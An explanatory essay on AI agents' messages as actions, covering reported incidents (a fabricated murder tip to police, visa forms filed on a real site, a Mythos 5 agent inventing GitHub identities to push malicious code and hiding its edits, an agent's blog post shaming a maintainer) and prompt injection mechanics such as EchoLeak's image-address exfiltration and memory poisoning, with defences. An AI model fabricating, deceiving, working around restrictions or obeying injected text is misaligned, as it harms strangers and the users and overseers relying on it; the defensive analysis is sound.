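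A model may also recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training couldn't have included descriptions of them, but the training of later models may well have. If a model behaves well because it recognises a famous blackmail test, we can't infer from the result what it would do after finding a real secret in a real mailbox. Pressure has also occurred outside tests, when an agent tried to shame a software maintainer in public.

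The owner of the rental firm can often spot a threat in a single email. A person who read the message about the unpaid debts before it went out would probably stop it. A hint would be harder to catch, because "I noticed you haven't told your business partner about the loan" might be friendly or menacing depending on what came before.

### Can a reply to the user be an action?

In the controlled experiments, the AI persuaded participants through plain replies. The petition was on an ordinary website, and the participants signed it themselves. A rule that covered only tool calls and outgoing messages would not have applied to these conversations, even though they led to signatures and donations.

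The participants in the experiments used an AI that was working for the researchers, who had told it which position to defend. An owner talking to their own assistant is in a different situation, but a customer who chats with a car dealer's assistant is in the same one. When an AI works for someone other than the user, a persuasive reply serves much the same purpose as a sales email, and it makes sense to hold it to the same standard.

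Suppose instead that the owner asks the assistant to make the best case for changing suppliers, knowing that the arguments will be one-sided. Scanlon's view seems right here, and it would be insulting and useless for software to withhold the arguments. The owner also couldn't approve the reply before receiving it, because approving it would require reading it.

A reply that asks for permission is a harder case. If the firm requires approval for large purchases, the assistant might write, "This is the lowest price they have ever offered, and it ends at noon. Shall I accept?" The owner clicks yes. The approval requirement has worked as intended, but the owner relied on the assistant's description to decide. If the price was lower last month, or there is no deadline, the assistant has in effect made the purchase through the owner.

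This could happen without any scheming by the assistant, which might have misread the quote or repeated a false deadline from the supplier's email. But an assistant with aims of its own would have good reason to try to influence the person who approves its requests. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI could sway even its human auditors. If the approval screen shows the supplier's original quote as well as the assistant's account of it, the owner can compare the two.

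A reply can count as an action when it steers the user towards something that serves the agent or somebody else and leaves the user in a poor position to judge it. Whether it counts depends on what the user knows and whom the agent is working for, not on whether the text went through a tool.

### Why checking each message is not enough

Mill's two speakers express the same opinion about corn dealers, but the crowd outside the dealer's house makes one of them dangerous. A content filter that read only their words would have to pass both or block both. A filter that checks an AI agent's attempts at persuasion has the same problem, and the circumstances that matter may be spread over many messages.

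A series of messages can persuade in a way that no single message does. In the petition experiments, one successful method was building from small commitments to larger ones. The rental firm's assistant could do the same by asking a customer on Monday whether safety matters to them, mentioning on Tuesday that small diggers can tip over, and suggesting on Wednesday that they hire a bigger one. Each message might be true and polite, so a reviewer who saw only Wednesday's would have no reason to object.

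The recipient matters too. It is ordinary to write "The offer ends tonight" to a building contractor, but much less acceptable to write it to a customer who has phoned three times that day because they can't remember what they ordered. The finding that personal information added less than half a point to the average effect doesn't rule out this kind of harm, because a few easily led people may barely change an average over thousands of volunteers.

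Scale also matters. The Zurich researchers manually checked each comment for harmful content and posted only those that passed. But this check couldn't detect the absence of consent or measure what a thousand such comments would do to a forum that relies on its members trusting each other.

Some controls don't require anyone to read the messages. Limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its advantage over the coached debaters, though it was still very persuasive, about as much as they were. Participants also thought the slower AI made weaker arguments and felt they learned less from it, with both ratings falling by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A customer with a complicated question about diggers might prefer a longer answer.

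## What have agents' messages done to real people?

Most of the people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to talk to an AI. The Reddit users hadn't, but a researcher read each of the AI's comments before posting it. Since late 2025, agents have written to strangers without anyone reading the messages first. They have invented a witness statement for the police, applied for visas, made up people to support their own arguments, sent a famous programmer a thank-you message that annoyed him, and attacked a volunteer's character.

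As far as anyone knows, none of these messages caused serious harm. But in almost every case, a fairly simple rule would have forbidden the message, and the people running the agent either hadn't thought of the rule or had nothing in place to enforce it.

### A false tip about a murder

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The model had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police.

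The model told the police, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked them to get in touch. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's admission that the page contained no description. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so the police couldn't have got in touch.

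The tip reached the Philadelphia Police Department at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. It was marked as spam and never went to homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police didn't explain why. If the empty contact fields were the reason, a false tip with an invented name and phone number might have reached the investigators.

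Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. The police, who hadn't noticed the tip, called the delay "unacceptable". If detectives had received it, they could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic had given the model a list of things it must never do: log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The list didn't mention submitting forms. The model apparently followed the first four rules, and whether it broke the fifth depends on what "destructive" means. A false tip doesn't delete anything, but it can waste an investigator's time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The rule against entering personal data may have made things slightly worse if it led the model to leave out a name, which made the tip anonymous.

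The list covers only what can go wrong with accounts, money and data. It has no rule against telling someone something false, even though a person read the form. Whoever wrote the list was perhaps thinking of the model as a program that operates websites.

Anthropic says the model "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but adds that its view may change. This is plausible, since the task was to produce examples. The model may have been writing somewhat like Austin's actor speaking on stage, but the police, unlike a theatre audience, had no warning that the words were fiction. Bot Mutiny quotes their complaint that the system presented fabricated information as though it came from a person who knew something about a murder.

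Anthropic and the police could both be right. Anthropic worries about its models becoming deceptive, so it has reason to care whether this one meant to deceive, but the model's intent makes no difference to a detective with a false lead.

### Twenty visa applications

Claude also submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the 9 October report that disclosed the police tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) says that in one case the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic didn't name the website.

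The US State Department did identify itself. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a department official said a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public form, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. These are probably the forms in Anthropic's report. The applications were incomplete, and *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load. If that is correct, the model was supposed to practise on a copy and used the real form when the copy didn't work.

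The department processed none of the applications, and the official said nobody had compromised its systems. Twenty incomplete forms are a small nuisance to a department that handles millions of applications a year. But a White House task force on AI, which President Trump had created days before, responded by announcing that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It specified no penalties.

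An application is both a request and a step in an official procedure, like the form the rental firm might use to withdraw its application to close a road. The same answers typed into a practice copy of the site would not have been a request to anyone, and a model that treats the copy and the real site as interchangeable misses this important difference.

It is harder to say which rule was missing here than in the Philadelphia case. The model seems to have been correctly instructed to stop before submitting, but nothing enforced that instruction when it didn't stop. A test environment that blocked the submission would have prevented this even if the model had misunderstood its task.

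Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This description fits the visa forms well, at least on Cross's account, because the practice site had failed and the model carried on anyway. It fits the police tip less well, because nothing was blocking the model and filling in the form was an easy way to do what the test asked for.

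*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests after these discoveries.

### Invented people on GitHub

The most serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it challenged agents to hack into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, according to its *Incident Report*.

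AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took "unsanctioned action" (AISI's term for action beyond the scope of the test) against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

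Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that kept trying to get harmful code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss software. Anyone can propose a change to the project, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to accept it.

The agent looked up the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. A maintainer who hears from several people that a change is needed has some reason to think that it is. Asking for a change is ordinary on GitHub, and the deception was mainly in who seemed to be asking. The Zurich researchers had done something similar on Reddit, but they chose to use false identities, whereas nobody had told this agent to.

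When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code, and wrote some messages for other machines. An agent in the same test left public notes offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

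The maintainer refused the code. Another person, who suspected that it was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that some actions had a limited effect on the outside world but found no evidence of harm. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. A tired maintainer who believed the invented supporters could have accepted the code and passed it on to everyone who used the project.

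General network monitoring flagged unusual data transfers to AISI's security team on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions, including their messages to people, in real time.

AISI's explanation, which resembles Anthropic's, is that the challenge was hard and the agent kept looking for a way to solve it. In some runs AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going outside the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the information they needed, so this mistake doesn't fully explain why.

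AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) or to use the internet only for downloading tools. It says such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. A firm that hires human hackers to test its defences would normally agree with them in advance on whom they may try to fool, even though it trusts them.

### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

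The model would have a partial excuse if it believed that the maintainer was a character in the test, since people don't blame a player for lying to a character in a video game. In August, AISI couldn't say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and called the evidence mixed.

AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately and published their results on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026) and didn't treat the test setting as an excuse for them.

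Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) examined the excuse more directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the test as a simulation and read the model's reasoning as it worked. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, but the reasons it gave didn't support that conclusion. The researchers also asked the model whether an attack would harm real people, and it still frequently attacked in situations where it answered yes.

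The second finding weakens the excuse more. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones and attacks them has made a factual error, which clearer information might correct. Clearer information wouldn't help with a model that correctly identifies the people as real when asked and attacks them anyway.

The rebuilt test was a simulation, so the model was correct that nobody in it was real, even though its reasons were bad. The experiment therefore can't show how often the model would attack people outside a test, but it does show that what the model writes about its targets is a poor guide to what it will do to them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results for models from other companies, and warn that bad justifications make agents harder to monitor. A person who skims the reasoning and reads "this maintainer is part of the exercise" may well not investigate further.

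Anthropic reached a related conclusion about four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says these models had a better excuse, because the testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic still judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

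None of this would have helped the maintainer, because someone on GitHub can't tell whether a message comes from a person, an agent that knows it is lying, or an agent that thinks it is in an exercise.

### Trouble without a security test

The remaining cases involved no hacking challenge. According to Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report, Claude Opus 4.6 in rare instances sent emails without permission in order to complete a task. Anthropic published neither the text nor the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether the emails were harmless queries or something closer to accepting a $4,800 quote. In these cases, the user did not confirm the email before it went out, a safeguard that OpenAI recommended in 2023. Instructing the model to ask first might not be enough to prevent such emails, but a mail tool that waits for the user's click would be.

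Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. In February 2026 he turned down a change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project had set that task aside for human newcomers. The agent's owner, who has stayed anonymous, had set it up to find and fix problems in open-source scientific software.

The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post about him, using his name. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI contributors and speculated that he felt threatened by them. The agent also linked to the post in the GitHub discussion, where Shambaugh and the other maintainers would see it.

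Shambaugh didn't change his mind, and he described the episode on his blog. The agent later published an apology, but people had already read its original post. Shambaugh worried about what a future employer, or an employer's AI system, might conclude after searching for his name. The agent's owner eventually came forward anonymously and said they hadn't told the agent to write the post and hadn't read it before publication, which nobody else can easily check.

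The post resembles output (e), in which the rental firm's assistant writes that a rival's machine failed an inspection. Somebody could check that claim, but much of the attack on Shambaugh consisted of guesses about his motives, which no fact-checker could have marked as false. A rule that a person must read any public post about a named individual would have covered both.

It is also a real but milder example of the pressure that Anthropic had studied in its fictional blackmail tests. The agent made no threat and asked for nothing in exchange for silence. Still, a maintainer who has seen a colleague shamed for a refusal has a reason to accept the next agent's code, one unrelated to its quality.

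The mildest case happened two months earlier in AI Village, a project where anyone can watch several agents, each with its own computer and email account, work towards a goal. In December 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day an agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work.

Pike was furious and said so online. He hadn't asked for the email, and he objected to the AI industry in general. The agents had no rule against sending unsolicited email until the organisers added one afterwards. The email wasted Pike's time and lost his goodwill, but did no other harm.

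The email fails as a speech act. People value thanks partly because somebody felt grateful and took the trouble to write. If nobody did, the thanks are what Austin called an abuse, like an insincere promise. The email might have been worthless to its recipient even if everything it said about Go was true and pleasant.

The number of emails also matters. One unwanted email takes a few seconds to delete, but agents can write them at almost no cost, and a well-known programmer has no way to opt out of well-meant messages from everyone's agents.

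### What the words did

The table sorts the cases by what the words did. It leaves out the emails by Claude Opus 4.6, because their content isn't public.

| What the words did | Case | Who received them | What limited the harm | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse | Murder tip, July 2026 | Philadelphia police | The tip was marked as spam | Don't submit forms to real organisations |
| Apply | 20 visa forms, May and August 2026 | US State Department | The department didn't process them | A block on submission, to back up the instruction |
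| Impersonate | Fake supporters on GitHub, July 2026 | A software maintainer and other people | The maintainer refused the code | Don't deceive anyone outside the test |
| Disparage | Post about Scott Shambaugh, February 2026 | Shambaugh and the public | Shambaugh answered publicly | A person reads posts about named people |
| Intrude | Thank-you email, December 2025 | Rob Pike | The message was short and polite | Don't email strangers who haven't asked |

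The tip named no suspect, so "accuse" is a loose description. It offered evidence against whoever the police might already have suspected, which could have been worse than naming someone at random, because it might have seemed to confirm their suspicion.

Searle's classes are as poor a guide to danger here as they were for the rental firm's outputs, since the visa forms and the pressure on the maintainer are both directives. The cases are easier to tell apart by who received the words and what that person might have done next. A detective might have questioned somebody, and the maintainer might have passed harmful code on to the project's users, while Pike could only delete the email.

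A 2022-style content filter would probably have passed the visa forms, the thank-you and even the tip about a murder. It might also have passed the post about Shambaugh, since calling someone prejudiced is normal in public argument.

Rules about tools would have worked better only if they had covered the ordinary ways of reaching people. The testers in Philadelphia's case had thought about logins and purchases, but the model did its damage by filling in a text box and clicking a button. An agent can write to strangers through any website with a contact form, even if its developer hasn't given it a tool for sending messages.

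In three of the five cases, the harm stayed small because of the recipient. The police had a spam filter, the State Department hadn't processed the forms, and the maintainer was suspicious. An agent's developer can't count on recipients to limit the harm. The rental firm's assistant may write to a supplier who is in a hurry, or to a customer who believes any message from the firm's address.

### What incident reports cannot show

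These cases show that agents can send such messages without anyone asking them to. We can learn very little from them about how often this happens, because nobody knows how many messages agents send in total. Philadelphia received one false tip, which could be one in a hundred forms that agents submitted or one in ten million.

AISI's case is the exception, since AISI published the number of runs. But the rate of 10 in 122 runs can't be assumed for an office assistant, because the task was to break into a network, some of the prompts were wrong, and the agents had open internet access without the developers' usual filters. AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in that configuration.

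It is less clear how much the missing filters mattered to the messages. AISI had switched off filters designed to stop cyberattacks, which might well have blocked the malicious code but might not have flagged a polite comment from an invented person. The email to Pike and the post about Shambaugh came from agents outside any security test, so removing safeguards can't fully explain unwanted messages.

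Reports also depend on who chooses to publish. Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it searched its own records and disclosed what it found. A company that never looked would have fewer reported incidents. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have reported would therefore be a mistake, and it would discourage them from reporting more.

Even a company that searches hard can miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for break-ins that had happened during security tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It then discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth, so it widened the search to about 481 million. An automated first stage passed 9.2 million of these to Claude for closer review. The wider search found no further case of similar or worse severity.

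That result is reassuring about break-ins, but Anthropic published it on 9 September and didn't find the police tip until 28 September. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than a break-in. But a search for signs that a model has entered somebody's computer may miss a few sentences in a public form. To find harmful messages, a reviewer has to ask whether the message was true and whether the model should have been writing to that person at all.

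The developer also usually judges how much harm was done. Anthropic says that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", which is probably fair given what happened to the tip and the visa forms. It left most of the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but outsiders can't ask those organisations whether they agree about the impact.

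Cases where an agent passes as a person are a further gap in the record, and a harder one to close. The police and the State Department learned what had happened because Anthropic told them. Shambaugh and Pike knew at once that they were dealing with an AI because the agents didn't hide it. Someone who believes an agent is a person has nothing to report, so the case won't appear in any count unless the agent's developer happens to read the right transcript.

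## How can plain text set off a machine?

The people who received these messages could ignore or refuse them. But a text read by a program can take effect without anyone's agreement, even before any person has seen it.

Computers have always acted on text, but the text used to need an exact form. A misplaced comma could stop a command from working. An agent can act on ordinary sentences, so an email or a note to a colleague can now set off an action, such as deleting a database, that once required a command.

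### Why an agent may obey its mail

Suppose the owner of the rental firm asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The application gives the model the owner's request and the emails as one long sequence of text. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month's messages to an outside address. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 uses a similar example to explain *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read. If the attack works, the assistant forwards the messages as though the owner had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about the recipients.

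Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they can't reliably tell whose instructions those are, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a box meant for something else, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by accepting only input in a strict format. But ordinary language has no strict format, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, so developers can't check an email in the same way.

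People often confuse prompt injection with *jailbreaking*, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its rules. Willison worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore both, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model company's problem. But prompt injection usually harms the user, who may only have asked for a summary.

### When showing a reply sends it somewhere

The safety of the summary, output (a), depends on the window that displays it, although the summary looks like the safest of the assistant's six outputs because it goes only to the owner.

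Many chat windows turn a model's text into a formatted page with links and images. To show an image, the model writes a web address, and the window sends a request to the computer at that address. The request includes the address itself, so if the address contains a customer's phone number, whoever runs that computer can read the number in a log, even if there is no image at that address.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to use this against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. They called it EchoLeak. As Reddy and Gujral describe it, the attacker sends the employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about something at work, it retrieves the email along with internal documents. It follows the instructions and writes a reply that includes an image address with confidential information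 in it. The window tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to click anything and sees, at most, what looks like a broken image.

Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so a rule requiring approval for every outgoing email would have had nothing to catch.

Microsoft already had three defences. One program looked for injected instructions in incoming text but missed those phrased as a normal request to the human recipient. Another removed outside links from Copilot's replies but didn't recognise one way of writing them. Finally, the window loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch material from other addresses on request.

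Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from a working commercial system, while Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison lists similar flaws going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. If the type of attack was that well known, it is more worrying that it got past three defences at a company as large as Microsoft.

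A developer can try to stop the model from following the email's instructions or stop the window from sending the data. The second is more dependable, and Willison reports that companies have usually fixed such flaws that way. For example, the window can load images only from addresses the company controls, as long as none of those addresses forwards requests elsewhere. Links need similar treatment, because clicking one also sends its address.

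Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text so that the model treats it as information, and keeping strangers' emails out of answers about internal projects. They think these measures can't stop the automatic leak by themselves, but that strict limits on loading can. They ran no experiments, so this is only their judgement. It is reasonable, though, because if the window never requests the image, it doesn't matter what address the model wrote.

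A reply is supposed to go only to the person using the agent. In EchoLeak, the display software turned a reply into an outgoing message by loading an image in it. Asking the owner to approve each reply wouldn't have helped, because the software would have loaded the image while showing the reply for approval.

### When another agent reads the message

In output (f), the rental firm's assistant emails the supplier's agent to ask it to cancel an order. The supplier's software passes the email to the agent, which writes a call to a tool such as `cancel_order`, and the tool cancels the order. Nobody gave the rental firm's assistant access to the supplier's order system, but its email has changed a record there. In Searle's terms the email is a directive, which a hearer can normally refuse. But if the supplier's agent acts on every cancellation request it receives, sending the email is enough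 to cancel the order.

This is convenient if the rental firm wants to cancel its own order. But the supplier's agent needs the power to cancel any customer's order. If the assistant writes 4417 by mistake, the agent may cancel another customer's delivery, and a dishonest competitor could send the same email on purpose.

Computer scientists call this the *confused deputy* problem. A program has authority to do something, and someone without that authority gets the program to do it for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one gave the name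 of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argues that the compiler "serves two masters". It used Tymshare's authority to save statistics and was supposed to use the customer's authority to save debugging notes, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Forbidding certain file names wouldn't have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have had to update the list whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

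Hardy's solution is to replace file names with *capabilities*. A capability is like a key that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a key to the file that should receive the notes. Customers have no key to the billing file, so they couldn't make the compiler write to it.

The supplier could do something similar by giving the customer a secret code for each order and making `cancel_order` require it. An email with the wrong order number, or from a competitor, would then fail even if it convinced the supplier's agent. The code wouldn't help if the rental firm's own assistant had been tricked, though, because the assistant could read the code in the firm's mail and send a valid cancellation.

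Language models make the problem harder. Tymshare's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging notes, so in principle a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A model receives its principal's wishes and a stranger's in the same stream of text and has to tell them apart.

A chain of agents also makes it harder to see who asked for what. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Instructions in one-pixel type in a web guide led the main agent to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then have a second agent, which controlled a browser, send them to a malicious site just by visiting a web page.

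An agent can also set off another agent without making a request. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of a group of agents defending a computer network. One mistakes normal traffic for an attack and reports it. The others accept the report and start isolating machines, which causes an outage. "We are under attack" is an assertive, and under FIPA ACL the first agent would have sent it as an `inform`, the label that seemed safe enough to let through. A report works as an order if the receiving software has a standing instruction to act on it.

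### When the text waits

Some text takes effect long after an agent writes it. A script saved on a server is only a file until a person or a timer runs it. A will also takes effect later, but the person who signs it knows what will trigger it, while an agent that saves a script may not.

Programmers leave comments in their code to explain it to each other, and the computer skips them when it runs the program. But a coding agent reads the comments, so a comment may now change what happens to the code.

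Public requests and bug reports on GitHub work the same way. Willison describes a flaw in a GitHub connection that let an agent read reports from anyone, look at a user's private code and propose public changes. An attacker could file a report containing instructions and wait for somebody to ask an agent to go through the reports. The agent might then copy private information into a public proposal. The EchoLeak email also did nothing until the employee asked a question that made Copilot retrieve it. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a classification of attacks that persist over time, uses EchoLeak as its case study.

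An agent's memory can hold such a text. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which someone planted false facts and instructions in the model's long-term memory, where they affected its answers weeks later. By then the user may not realize that an old document influenced the answer.

Suppose a customer's email to the rental firm mentions a new bank account for refunds, and the assistant saves this in the customer's file. The email is from a fraudster. Three weeks later, another agent handles a genuine refund, finds the account in the file and pays it. If the firm checks each step separately, it sees a routine note in the first week and a refund of the correct amount, to the account on file, in the fourth. Neither looks wrong. The dangerous fact is that the account number came from an unverified email, and the file may not record that. (Some newer defences try to keep track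 of where data came from.)

The saved draft, output (b), is harmless as long as only the owner looks in the drafts folder. If the owner later sets up a second agent and asks it to "send anything that's ready", that agent may send the $4,800 acceptance.

### Treating every way out as a danger

Willison's *lethal trifecta* is a simple test for the risk of data theft. An agent is dangerous if it has access to private data, reads material that an attacker might control, and can communicate with the outside world. Communication can include sending an email, loading an image or showing the user a link to click. The mail assistant meets all three conditions because it needs them to do its job. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

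Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work by itself. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

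Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to send the user's private mail to an attacker. The developer could remove [A] by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. Removing [B] would leave the assistant without a real mailbox, which is fine for testing but no use to the rental firm. The developer could also limit [C] by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft.

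The third property covers both saying and doing. Meta groups sending an email with deleting a file because an attacker can use either. It also treats web requests as communication. Meta's hypothetical travel agent may visit web addresses that a trusted source returned but not ones it has built itself. That restriction would also block a leak like EchoLeak.

But the Rule of Two protects against attackers, and an acceptance can go wrong without one. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or the spread of spam. If the firm lets the assistant write freely to trusted recipients, the supplier will surely be one of them, so output (d) goes out without approval. Removing private data isn't enough either. As far as we know, the model that sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip had no private data to leak, so it could have satisfied the rule and still sent the tip.

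OWASP, an organisation best known for its lists of common security flaws, takes a broader view. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) introduced its list for agents.

| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions give the agent a new aim |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it shouldn't have, like a confused deputy |
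| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other component the agent relies on is malicious |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs harmful code it has found or written |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory affects later work |
| Insecure communication between agents | An agent accepts a forged or altered message as genuine |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others |
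| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may hide it |

Only human-agent trust exploitation requires persuading a person. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a false entry in an agent's memory leads it to tell a finance worker that a payment has passed its checks, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment.

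Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe these risks as the "lived experience" of early users, which is a slight overstatement. EchoLeak, their example of goal hijacking, had no known victims. But in their example of a rogue agent, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database.

### How often do injections succeed?

Current models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. It selected the attacks from public competitions because they worked against several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, according to the September 2026 results published by Anthropic.

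| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time. No attempts succeeded when it used ordinary tools.

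Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, so they may do better in Anthropic's products. In 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, a filter for dangerous topics caused an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to take over, but attacks succeeded about as rarely in those runs as in the others. Anthropic also left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it. The models in the table therefore faced attacks designed for other models, and a determined attacker could design new ones for them.

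The measured success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on which attacks are tested. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September, the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate was 4.8%. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, but OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

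An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting and the number of attempts. In February, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and a series of 200 succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. These figures come from different tests, so we can't use them to measure exactly how much models have improved since.

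Buyers can't easily compare companies either. When VentureBeat looked at the safety documents available in spring 2026, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for Gemini.

Even at a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who sends the email to 10,000 assistants can expect about ten to obey it, if the benchmark's rate holds. Willison similarly criticizes products that advertise stopping 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security.

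### A reader the model can't see

Even if the rental firm's assistant never obeyed an injected instruction, its messages could still set off other people's software. The firm can choose a model that resists attacks, but it doesn't control which model its supplier uses, and that may be one of those that fail a quarter or half of such tests.

The assistant also can't tell whether a person or an agent will read its email. "Please cancel order 4471" might reach a clerk, who notices that the digger is already on the lorry and phones to check, or an agent that cancels the order within seconds. The supplier could replace the clerk with an agent and keep the same address. The recipient field in the tool call only determines where the message goes first.

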